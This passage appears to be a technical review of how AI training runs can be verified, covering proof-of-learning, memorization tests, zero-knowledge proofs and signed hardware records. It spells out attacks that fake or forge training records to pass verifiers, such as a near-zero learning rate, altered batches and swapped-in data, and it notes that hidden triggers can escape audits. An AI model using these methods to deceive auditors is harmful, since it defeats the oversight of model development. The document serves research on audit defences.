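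To test the order of the data, the verifier measures how much the latest segment increased the model's memorization of texts from the whole dataset, and takes the median. If the claimed segment is false, each of its texts has an even chance of being above this median. If 40 of 50 sampled texts are above it, the p-value is about 1 in 84,000.

Another test estimates how much of a segment the developer left out. The verifier finds the increase in memorization that only 10% of validation texts fall below, and counts how many of the claimed training texts also fall below it. Suppose 1% of the texts the model really trained on do. If the developer secretly skipped half the segment at random, the skipped texts behave like validation texts, so the total is

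0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

Dividing by 10% gives an estimate of 55%, slightly above the true 50%. The estimate is an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped, so a high value doesn't prove cheating, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to re-run.

### Attacks caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints after the start, and simulated several kinds of cheating.

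| What the developer did | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed data | Higher estimates of missing data than for honest segments, even at 5% |
| Joined the records of two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of data from before the join |
| Filled a gap by averaging two checkpoints in different proportions | Normal validation loss, but no memorization of the claimed segments |
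| Secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment | Normal memorization, but an unusually large change in the weights |
| Secretly added 5% more data, in the form of computer code, to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights |

Secretly added data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier can't measure the memorization of texts she doesn't have. She has to notice that the weights moved further than expected during a segment of training, then re-run that segment. If the developer added data to every segment, none would stand out, so Choi and colleagues also re-run some at random to find out how far the weights should move without added data. None of these checks detects a modest addition to a few segments.

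The protocol's tests are much better at confirming that the listed data were used in training than at showing that nothing else was. They can't rule out that a developer trained on a few copyrighted books or planted a hidden trigger. A developer might also disguise an addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which would shrink the change in the weights.

Checking the losses takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on a number of texts equal to 1% of the segment. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. Re-running suspicious segments takes additional computation.

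### How many segments to re-run

Re-running is the stronger test, but the verifier can afford it only for a sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier selects n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and reaching a 99% chance takes 459 checks. If only 0.1% are false, reaching a 99% chance takes about 4,600 checks.

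If a run has many segments, the number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If the transcript has 100,000 segments, 459 checks repeat less than half a percent of the training. If it has 1,000 segments, ten of them false, the verifier needs to check about 370, or 37% of the training, for the same 99% chance of finding a false one. Shorter segments mean the verifier repeats less training, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. For the model with 8 billion weights, 100,000 checkpoints would take up 1.6 petabytes.

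Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had only 18 segments. If one were false, a verifier who re-ran three at random would have a 1 in 6 chance of finding it. Memorization tests cover every segment, so the verifier can use them to choose the most suspicious ones to re-run.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, accept that some cheating will go undetected and try to make it unprofitable. Their scheme is designed for a market on a blockchain, a public ledger without a central operator, where strangers train models for a reward. The system assigns each prover a seed based partly on the prover's identity, so a model trained earlier or stolen from someone else won't match. Once the prover has published a hash of the weights after every stage, the verifier chooses α stages at random and re-runs them. The weights must match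 exactly or almost exactly, which removes the wide tolerance that earlier attacks exploited.

Suppose honest training costs M, the reward is 2M, and a prover caught cheating receives nothing but pays no fine. A prover who trains a share ρ of the stages honestly and fakes the rest at no cost can expect a profit of about

2M × ρ^α − ρM

An honest prover earns M. With ten checks, a prover who fakes 10% of the stages passes 35% of the time and loses 0.2M on average. A prover who fakes one stage in 1,000 passes 99% of the time but earns 0.981M on average, because faking saves 0.001M and lowers the expected reward by more than that. At this reward, honest training is the most profitable choice even with a single check.

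Verifiers also need a reason to check proofs carefully. If cheating is unprofitable, nearly all proofs will be honest, and a verifier can save effort by approving everything. But once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. They address it by having provers train some randomly chosen stages with one of two alternative seeds. Five verifiers check the same stages independently. Each verifier earns a reward for every alternative seed they identify correctly and pays twice that amount for a wrong report, so a verifier who guesses loses money on average.

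In tests on small image classifiers, each verifier re-ran 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% of the training time. For five verifiers, that adds up to about 31%, which is a lot of computation for a large model.

The scheme suits provers who cheat to save computation, but a developer may instead cheat to hide something. In the example above, if one false stage concealed something worth more than about 2% of the training cost, cheating would be profitable, and ten checks would miss that stage 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a prover may benefit from corrupting a model, and suggest adding anomaly detection. A regulator could instead impose large fines, but these would deter cheating only if detection were likely enough.

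### Tests on language models by 2026

Choi and colleagues also tried the memorization tests on the published checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models. By the end of training, it had almost disappeared in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, probably because the learning rate was so low by then, but it was still clear in the largest. This trend is encouraging for larger models, though Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, trained on about 600 times as many tokens as Choi and colleagues' GPT-2. The Pythia experiments also tested only part of the protocol, since Pythia's developers hadn't computed their seeds from the data.

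Reinforcement learning, now a common part of post-training, is a more basic obstacle. The model generates much of its own training text during training, so the developer can't compute a seed from the complete dataset beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. A developer could still use the protocol for pretraining, but a verifier would need another way to check the later phases.

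Re-running the training also requires a verifier who has suitable hardware and is allowed to see the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes this requirement and proposes a cryptographic proof instead. *Training Witnesses* (2026) relies on signed records made during training. For treaties between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. It also proposes comparing the transcript with fragments of the weights that individual chips saved during training, so that a developer couldn't leave an entire training run out of its records.

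## Can a training record be faked?

Imagine a model with a single weight, and a training rule that moves the weight halfway towards each data point in turn. (This is gradient descent with a learning rate of ½ and a loss of ½(weight − data point)².) If the weight starts at 0, the data points 4 and 2 move it to 2 and then leave it there. The points 2 and 3 move it to 1 and then to 2. The final weight is the same, so nobody can tell from it which data the developer used. In general, a first point a and a second point b give a final weight of a/4 + b/2, which equals 2 for infinitely many pairs.

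The intermediate value distinguishes the two histories. A weight of 2 after one step means the first data point was 4, and a weight of 1 means it was 2. This is why proof-of-learning requires checkpoints. But a liar can make up the checkpoint too. Someone who knows only the final weight could claim an intermediate value of 5 and work out that the data would have to be 10 and −1.

Finding data that fit is much harder in a network with millions of weights, but two kinds of people have a reason to try. Someone who has stolen the final weights needs a whole training record, and making one with less work than training is called spoofing. A developer with a genuine record may want to hide some of its data, and replacing those data while keeping the checkpoints is called forging.

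### Four kinds of spoofing

Jia and colleagues assume that the thief knows the weights, the architecture and the settings, and can use and alter the training data, but doesn't know the seeds or the order of the batches. They distinguish four kinds of spoofing. The examples in the table use the one-weight model, whose genuine record lists the data 4 and 2 and the weights 0, 2 and 2.

| Kind | What the thief produces | Example |
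|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the genuine record | Data 4 and 2; weights 0, 2, 2 |
| Stochastic | A different record that ends at the stolen weights, with every step correct | Data 2 and 3; weights 0, 1, 2 |
| Structurally correct | A record with at least one false step that still passes | Data 2 and 2.9; weights 0, 1, 2 (the last step really gives 1.95) |
| Distillation-based | A correct record for another model that performs like the stolen one | Data 2 and 3.02; weights 0, 1, 2.01 |

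The successful attacks so far are best described as structurally correct, meaning that they produce an invalid training record that still passes verification. They work because the verifier has to tolerate some error, or because she re-runs only some of the training steps.

### Invented checkpoints and altered images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, borrowed a technique for fooling image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with imperceptible changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a batch of pictures that would make it produce an update of their choice.

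In the simplest attack, the thief trains a new network normally for a while, then alters one last batch to try to reach the stolen weights in a single step. This failed on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack took about as long as honest training, and its error was 28% of the distance between two independently trained networks, compared with 3% for an honest re-run.

Fang, Jia and colleagues also failed to make this attack work in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They suggest that an image has too few values to adjust, since a CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers and an update to the ResNet-20 network contains 270,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because a batch of 128 photographs contains about 393,000.

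Zhang and colleagues' second attack avoids the large jump:

1. Draw random starting values from the usual distribution, and arrange them so that the largest is in the position of the stolen model's largest weight, the second largest in the position of its second largest, and so on. The verifier's test for a random start checks only the distribution of the values, not their positions.
2. Place checkpoints at equal distances on the straight line from this start to the stolen weights, so close together that each gap is smaller than the verifier's tolerance δ.
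3. Alter each batch of images until training on it hardly moves the weights.

When the verifier loads a checkpoint and trains on the altered images, the weights barely change. The next checkpoint is less than δ away, so she accepts the step. Altering the images is fairly easy because it only requires lowering the model's loss on them. In one test, the loss fell from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient fell from 61 to 0.12.

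Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each step of the false record: one for the step itself and three for each of ten rounds of altering the images. A false record of 1,000 steps would therefore take 31,000 gradient computations, about 40% of the 78,000 that honest training took. Their third attack reduces the computation further by altering all the batches between two checkpoints together.

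The table gives the range of lengths at which a false record both passed and took less time than honest training. Shorter records had errors too large to pass, and longer ones took at least as much time as honest training.

| Network and data | Steps, altering one batch at a time | Steps, altering batches together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
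| ResNet-18, ten classes from ImageNet | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Fang and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the compute needed to fake a record. They measure it in forward passes, each of which computes the model's output once. An honest training step takes about three forward passes. After timing Zhang and colleagues' code, they estimate that each round of altering a batch takes 43. With ten rounds per step, a false record of 1,000 steps would take about 1.8 times as much compute as honest training, unless the thief alters the batches together.

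A verifier might notice that the thief's dataset is a slightly altered copy of the owner's. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common. The owner trained on one half, and the researchers used the other to build a false record that still passed verification.

The attack's more serious weakness is that it needs a generous tolerance. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and allowed an error of 10%. Fang and colleagues point out that the verifier should choose these numbers, not the thief. The attack stopped working when they reduced both numbers by a factor of ten.

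### A learning rate close to zero

Fang and colleagues found a simpler attack that works at any fixed tolerance. The thief again places checkpoints along a line to the stolen weights, but leaves the data unchanged and writes an extremely small learning rate into the record.

Suppose a thief has stolen the one-weight model, whose final weight is 2, and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.1. The thief claims that training took the weight from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.10, and so on up to 2.00, with a learning rate of one billionth. To check the step from 0.05 to 0.10, the verifier trains from 0.05. The weight stays at practically 0.05, which is within 0.1 of the recorded 0.10, so the step passes. All 40 steps pass this way, whatever data the thief lists. With a smaller tolerance, the thief would only need more steps.

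The thief's only significant work is calculating the checkpoints, which takes at most about one forward pass each. If honest training takes 100 steps between checkpoints, it uses as much compute as about 300 forward passes, so the false record takes about a third of a percent of the work. Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between independently trained networks. The false records passed even though the verifier re-ran every step.

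An inspector who read the settings would probably find such a low learning rate suspicious. But developers also lower the learning rate during legitimate training, and there is no obvious cutoff below which it indicates faking. Zhang and colleagues' altered images also have much the same effect at an ordinary learning rate.

A better defence is to compare the error with the size of the update. Let g be the update in the record and g′ the update that the verifier gets by re-running it. Fang and colleagues propose accepting the step only if

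‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where they set α to 1. In the one-weight example, g is 0.05 and g′ is practically zero, so the error of 0.05 is much too large. With α = 1, the rule also requires the two updates to point in similar directions, less than 60 degrees apart. Two unrelated updates to a large network would usually be at nearly 90 degrees.

In Fang and colleagues' tests, this rule rejected both their own false records and those made with altered images. In all five attempts, it accepted an honest run with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. They don't claim it will stop future attacks, since hardware and software also affect how far apart two honest updates are.

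### Hiding false steps behind large ones

Fang and colleagues' other attack targets verifiers who re-run only the Q largest updates in each epoch. The attacker places one checkpoint for each epoch on the line to the stolen weights. From each of these, the attacker trains honestly with a high learning rate for long enough to fill Q segments, then fills the rest of the epoch with evenly spaced checkpoints leading to the one placed for the next epoch. With Q = 5, the verifier always picked the five honestly trained segments.

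For example, with 390 steps per epoch and a checkpoint every ten steps, the thief has to do 50 steps of real training per epoch. Calculating the other checkpoints brings the total to about 16% of the computation needed for honest training.

In this example, 34 of the 39 segments in each epoch are false, so a verifier who re-ran one at random would have an 87% chance of picking a false one. She could still fail to recognize it as false if she relied on a fixed tolerance.

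Some safeguards from the previous section make these attacks harder. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, for example, the thief can't choose starting weights to suit the stolen model, and memorization tests can expose checkpoints made by averaging.

### Why nobody can prove that a defence works

Jia and colleagues' claim that faking a record takes at least as much work as training is therefore false for the checks they proposed. It may still be true for stochastic spoofing, where every step has to be correct. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and none worked.

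Two ResNet-20 networks trained independently on the same data ended about 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units from zero. Unrelated networks at that distance from zero would be about 78 units apart. An honest run is therefore extremely unlikely to end at the stolen weights by chance, so the thief has to steer training towards them.

A forger could try to steer training toward the stolen weights by choosing the order of the data. Fang and colleagues tested this on a different network by measuring the effect of training it on each example separately. No example moved it closer to the stolen weights, either at the start of training or after 200 epochs. They conclude that choosing the order can't work, but this doesn't strictly follow for batches, because averaging several updates can cancel out the parts that point in unhelpful directions.

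They also tried creating artificial data that would lead to the stolen weights, but lowering the training loss tended to increase the distance from those weights, and vice versa. Finally, they gave the thief a specially designed optimizer. This steadily reduced the distance, but after as much computation as honest training takes, the network was still far from the stolen weights.

These failures don't prove that every method of faking a record takes a lot of computation. A proof would have to show that knowing the final weights doesn't make it easier to find a valid training path to them. The one-weight model doesn't show how hard this is for a neural network, because finding a path in that model takes only simple arithmetic. A neural network's loss has many low points, with many paths to each, and researchers don't understand these paths well enough to say how hard it is to find one that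 leads to a particular point.

Setting the tolerance also depends on an unsolved problem. Fang and colleagues prove that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest re-runs, such as 99%. To calculate it, the verifier would need to know exactly how hardware noise affects the weights at that step, and nobody has fully described this.

To save work by checking only some steps, a verifier would need a small set of steps that can't all be correct if any other step is false. Fang and colleagues don't know how to find such a set, because that would require knowing how each update depends on the ones before it. Their attack on the largest updates shows that the size of an update isn't enough to identify these steps.

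### Replacing the data in a genuine record

Forging is easier in one respect, because the developer already has genuine checkpoints. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a developer who has promised to delete someone's data in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. Removing the effect of those data from a trained model is called machine unlearning. A dishonest developer might keep the model as it is and change only the record.

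Suppose the one-weight model trains on batches of two, and each step moves the weight halfway to the batch's average. The batch of 1 and 3 has the same average as the batch of 0 and 4, so if the developer has to delete the 3, it can list 0 and 4 instead and all the checkpoints will still be correct.

For a real network, the developer looks for a replacement batch by trial and error. At every step that used the unwanted example, it does the following:

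1. Take a random sample of the remaining training examples.
2. Draw M random batches from this sample.
3. Compute the update that each batch would produce, and put the batch that comes closest to the recorded update into the record.

Larger batches make this easier. If σ² is the total variance of the gradient for a single example, it is only σ²/b for the average over a batch of b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch gradient is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

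σ² / (b × ε²)

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 1,000, that is 10%, so at least nine in ten batches are within 0.1 of the average, and any two of those are within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero if the developer can make the batches large enough and collect unlimited new data. The replacement dataset doesn't have to share any examples with the original.

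In tests on LeNet-5, a small network trained on handwritten digits, the recorded weights differed from those produced by the replacement batch by less than 10⁻⁴, and by about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the replacements came from 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. A developer could therefore try to claim that it had trained on only a sixtieth of its data.

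Forging a training record can take more computation than retraining. To fake the deletion of one example, the developer has to replace the batch containing it in every epoch. If it tries M candidates for each replacement, a run of N epochs takes N × M gradient computations. Retraining on 60,000 images in batches of 1,000 takes only 60 gradient computations per epoch, so forging takes more work when M exceeds 60. The developer may still prefer to forge, because retraining produces a different model that might perform worse.

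### Denying that an example was in the data

A developer could also use forging to answer an accusation based on membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls the forged record a proof of repudiation. It is supposed to show that the developer could have produced the same or nearly the same model without the disputed example.

Running Thudi and colleagues' search separately for every example would take far too long, so the researchers reused forged batches and records for many examples. This made the process about a thousand times more efficient. They produced what they considered valid records for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 87.8% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. They checked the records' quality against five membership tests, including LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from the third section.

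The method fails for outliers, because no combination of ordinary examples has the same effect on the weights. For linear models, the researchers prove that a forger can't replace such examples with others. Outliers are often also the examples that a model memorizes most, so the accusations with the strongest evidence will probably be the hardest for a developer to deny. The researchers suggest that membership tests are better at telling unusual data from ordinary data than at identifying individual ordinary examples.

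A forged record that passes every check shows only that other data could have led to the same weights. A court would still have to decide whether the developer used the data in the record. Proof that an example could have been absent from training rebuts a claim that it was certainly used, but it doesn't refute independent evidence that it was.

### Is the forging error small enough?

Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ reveals a forgery depends on how it compares with the error of an honest re-run. Thudi and colleagues left open how large a tolerance a verifier should allow. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the honest error for several types of network, including transformers, on tables, images and text, and found that it was often several orders of magnitude smaller than the error from forging. A verifier who sets her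 tolerance by the actual hardware noise would therefore detect the existing attacks.

This includes the method used for proofs of repudiation. Its results still show the risk of verifiers allowing too much error, but they don't show that developers can generally deny membership claims.

Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier should accept no error, since a computer given the same instructions should produce the same result. They proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues consider the requirement unrealistic if the verifier doesn't have the original hardware and software. Before running a calculation, machine-learning software often tests several methods and picks the fastest on that machine, and the choice of method can change the rounding.

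Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches could give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, they express this as a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But most solutions are not usable data, because pixel values, for instance, have to be between 0 and 255, and each image needs a proper label. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a usable solution is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

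A strict tolerance helps only if the verifier re-runs a forged step. An example that appears once per epoch for 200 epochs affects 200 steps. If the run has 78,000 steps, a verifier who re-runs 100 of them at random has a 23% chance of checking at least one of the 200. To be sure of catching a single deleted example, she would have to re-run nearly every step.

Forging also relies on the developer's freedom to choose its batches. Thudi and colleagues placed no restrictions on the order of the data. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, removing an example would change the seed, so the genuine checkpoints would no longer fit the record. This defence must be in place before training starts, so it can't help with existing models.

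### How rare are suitable replacements?

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. A data point is usable if its gradient is within ε of the gradient of the point it replaces, and they studied how the volume of usable points shrinks as ε gets smaller. In the one-weight model, the gradient is the weight minus the data point, so the replacement has to lie within ε of the original. The usable range has length 2ε, so making ε ten times smaller makes the range ten times shorter.

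With more dimensions, the volume can shrink much faster. For data with d values, Dixit and colleagues prove under certain conditions that it is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces this limit by a factor of 10⁵⁰. They find the same pattern for batches, and prove that data drawn at random from an ordinary distribution would almost never be suitable.

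This result is compatible with Thudi and colleagues' proof that forging is always possible, because the two treat the tolerance differently. Thudi and colleagues keep the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow until almost any batch is close enough, whereas Dixit and colleagues shrink the tolerance. Which result is the better guide depends on how the tolerance compares with the natural variation between batches. Suliman and colleagues' measurements suggest that the tolerance can be made very small for existing attacks.

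Dixit and colleagues conclude that a successful forger would have to use unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect with statistical tests. This conclusion is less certain than the calculation. Suitable replacements are too rare to find by luck, but a forger can search for one or design it. The replacement doesn't have to resemble the original, since two data points can be far apart and still have nearly the same gradient. An auditor would also need to know what the developer's ordinary data look like, which may be difficult if the developer supplies all the samples.

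### Auditing a deletion

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify unlearning only by checking which algorithm the developer ran, not by examining the weights. This broader conclusion doesn't depend on how well their attack works. Many unlearning methods avoid retraining by adjusting the weights directly, and count as successful if the result is close to a model that never trained on the deleted data. But if training without the deleted data could have produced the original weights, the original model already meets this standard, and a developer could claim success without doing anything.

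The claim about the weights is well supported, because different data can lead to the same weights, as both the one-weight model and the reconstruction attacks on image classifiers show. An auditor can sometimes show that a deletion failed, such as when the model still reproduces a long, distinctive passage from the deleted text. But she can't confirm from the weights that a deletion succeeded, because a model may have trained on a text without keeping any detectable trace of it.

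Thudi and colleagues make the same claim about training records, but it needs qualifying here. Their proof shows that suitable replacement data exist for some datasets at any tolerance above zero, but not that a developer can find them for a particular dataset when the batch size is fixed in advance and the tolerance is close to hardware noise. A record can therefore be useful evidence of a deletion if the verifier re-runs enough of the recorded training.

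Developers can reduce the computation needed for such a check by planning for deletions. Thudi and colleagues describe a method called SISA, in which the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a network on each and combines the networks' outputs. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network trained on it. With ten equal parts, that is about a tenth of the original training, and an auditor could re-run all of it instead of relying on a sample. She would still need assurance that the deleted example wasn't also in one of the other nine parts.

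## Can cryptography or special hardware make a training record trustworthy?

In proof-of-learning, the verifier re-runs only some of the training steps and tolerates small errors, and the attacks in the previous section exploit both. A cryptographic proof can cover every step, allow no errors, and keep the data hidden from the verifier, but producing one for a large language model would currently take far too much computation. Making re-runs exact would take less, as would having the chips sign a record of what they ran.

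### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can make a commitment to its training data by publishing a short code computed from the data and a random number. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties a commitment needs. Nobody can work out the data from the code (hiding), and the developer can't later reveal different data that match the code (binding). A developer can commit to weights in the same way.

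A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about the committed data is true and reveals nothing else. An honest prover can always prove a true statement, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

It may seem that the only way to check a long calculation is to repeat it, but random tests can avoid this. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices A and B gives C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random list x of 1,000 numbers and compares

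A(Bx) with Cx

which takes three million. If all the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks use a more elaborate technique called sumcheck, which works on committed matrices that the verifier never sees.

### What a proof of training has to cover

To prove that a declared algorithm turned a committed dataset into committed weights, the developer has to prove the following for every step:

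- The batch came from the committed data, in the declared order.
- The model's outputs and loss on the batch follow from the current weights (the forward pass).
- The gradients follow from the loss (the backward pass).
- The new weights follow from the old weights, the gradients and the settings.
- The next step starts from exactly these weights.

The proofs use arithmetic on whole numbers, so the prover must round every value to a fixed number of digits and approximate functions such as exponentials or look them up in a table. Balan and colleagues report that one system, zkMLaaS, lost 1% to 4% of accuracy this way. Ordinary training rounds differently, so a developer who wants a proof generally has to plan for it before the run.

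The thief's trick of claiming a learning rate close to zero would fail against this kind of proof, because every recorded checkpoint has to follow exactly from the one before. As in proof-of-learning, the verifier must still check that the training didn't start from stolen weights.

### From logistic regression to image classifiers

Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols in 2023, but only for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of the inputs. *zkLLMPoT* reports a re-run of their code on a model with about 1,000 weights, in which the commitment took about an hour and the proof another ten minutes.

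*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system for proving how a neural network was trained. The prover makes a proof for each training step and combines it with the proof of the earlier steps, so the final proof covers the whole run. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training was. But making it takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, at 16 images per batch. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years. Splitting the work among many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

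Some systems are much faster per step. According to Balan and colleagues, *zkDL* (2023) takes less than a second for a batch of 64 on an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights. A million steps at that rate would take under 12 days. The two networks aren't directly comparable, because VGG-11 applies each weight at many places in an image and so does far more arithmetic per weight. *zkDL* also runs on graphics processors.

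Another system, Confidential-DPproof, lets the developer prove that they added the random noise that differential privacy requires. Nobody can check this from the finished weights. ZKAudit lets the developer prove how the model was trained and then answer questions about the committed data, such as whether it includes a particular copyrighted work. Balan and colleagues put the price of its audits at $108 to $8,456.

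| System | Model | Weights | What the proof covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | The whole training | 10 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | The whole training, including the noise | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
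| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | Llama, a language model | 1.1 billion | One forward pass over 512 tokens | 53 seconds |

Proofs of training can hide the data and the weights, but the verifier has to know the architecture and the training algorithm, which are often trade secrets. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proof in private and issue a certificate.

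### What the language-model systems prove

The last row of the table shows a much larger model and a shorter time because *zkLLMPoT* proves a different statement. It leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, and works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a measure, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts. The developer can no longer adapt the weights to them.
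4. The developer proves what loss the committed model has on these texts.

Suppose a developer claims to have fine-tuned a model on biomedical text. In published results that *zkLLMPoT* cites, such training lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof that the committed model has a loss of 0.99 on the auditor's texts is evidence that the model is good at biomedical text, but it gives no evidence about which data the developer used, how many steps the training took, or whether the developer trained the model at all. Someone who had stolen the model could commit to it and pass the same audit. *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading its certificate as a guarantee of provenance, although it calls the method a proof of training.

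The proof could still be useful for membership inference. Without seeing the weights, an auditor could choose a disputed text as the test text and get a loss that the developer can't falsify. The proof wouldn't make the membership test's false positive rate any easier to measure.

The timings are also provisional, because the researchers timed individual operations on artificial numbers and added up the results instead of timing a complete proof for a real model. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model that users receive.

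These timings give a rough idea of how long a full proof would take. Training a model with 1.1 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight takes 22 billion tokens, or 43 million sequences of 512. At 53 seconds per sequence, proving only the forward passes would take one processor about 72 years. Proving the gradients too would roughly triple that time. The training itself would take the same processor about two weeks at 35% of its maximum speed.

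Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since it usually takes far fewer steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove every step of training a LoRA adapter from a public model and a committed dataset. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for 2,048 tokens. That would be remarkably fast, given that *zkLLMPoT* needs at least 41 seconds for a forward pass over a quarter as many tokens in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The paper also digresses into recognizing gestures and emotions from Wi-Fi signals. Its figures need independent confirmation.

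A customer who pays for fine-tuning may not need a cryptographic proof. Balan and colleagues describe a method called vTune, in which the customer hides trigger phrases and responses in the data and later checks whether the model has learned them. If it has, this is good evidence that some fine-tuning on the data took place, but it doesn't show which method the provider used.

### Why processors disagree, and how to make them agree

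Re-running the training takes much less computation than proving it cryptographically, but hardware noise forces the verifier to accept approximate matches. The noise comes from rounding, which can change a sum when the numbers are added in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the result is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

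A graphics processor splits a sum of thousands of products among many units and then combines the partial sums. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) investigated what determines the order in which the partial sums are added when a language model answers prompts. The type of chip, the software and the dimensions of the calculation, including how many prompts the chip handled at once, nearly always determined the order. When these stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different chips of the same type. The only random differences came from atomic additions, where units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

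Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. For one attention layer of the model Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values from a 4,000-token text. The developer would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the size of each batch.

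Suliman and colleagues argued that a rule allowing no error was unrealistic for a verifier without the original hardware. Cankaya's program weakens that objection, but only for inference (running a finished model). Training adds the backward pass and sums across many chips, and some common software for these uses nondeterministic atomic additions. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya says that leading developers already prefer them, but this result does not establish that a large training run can be replayed exactly.

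If training were exactly repeatable, two parties could settle a dispute by examining a single step. Suppose a developer publishes a hash of the weights after each of a million steps, and an auditor repeats the run and gets a different final hash. They compare their hashes for step 500,000. If these match, the first disagreement comes later, and if not, it comes at that step or earlier. Each comparison halves the range, so after about 20 comparisons they reach one step where both started from the same weights and got different results. A judge then re-runs only that step. With ordinary hardware noise, two honest runs would differ after the first step, so the search would find only a rounding difference.

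*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) aims to make training repeatable enough for this kind of check. "Optimistic" means that the judge accepts the record unless someone objects. The judge has little to compute, though an auditor still has to repeat the training.

### Chips that sign what they ran

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip designed so that even the owner of the machine can't read or alter what happens inside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a device can issue a certificate that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. It could sign hashes of the code, the data, and the weights before and after each stretch of training. This takes little computation, because the chip doesn't have to prove that its arithmetic is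 correct. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the developer, who has the chip in its own building, hasn't broken into it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections of SGX, Intel's version of the technology.

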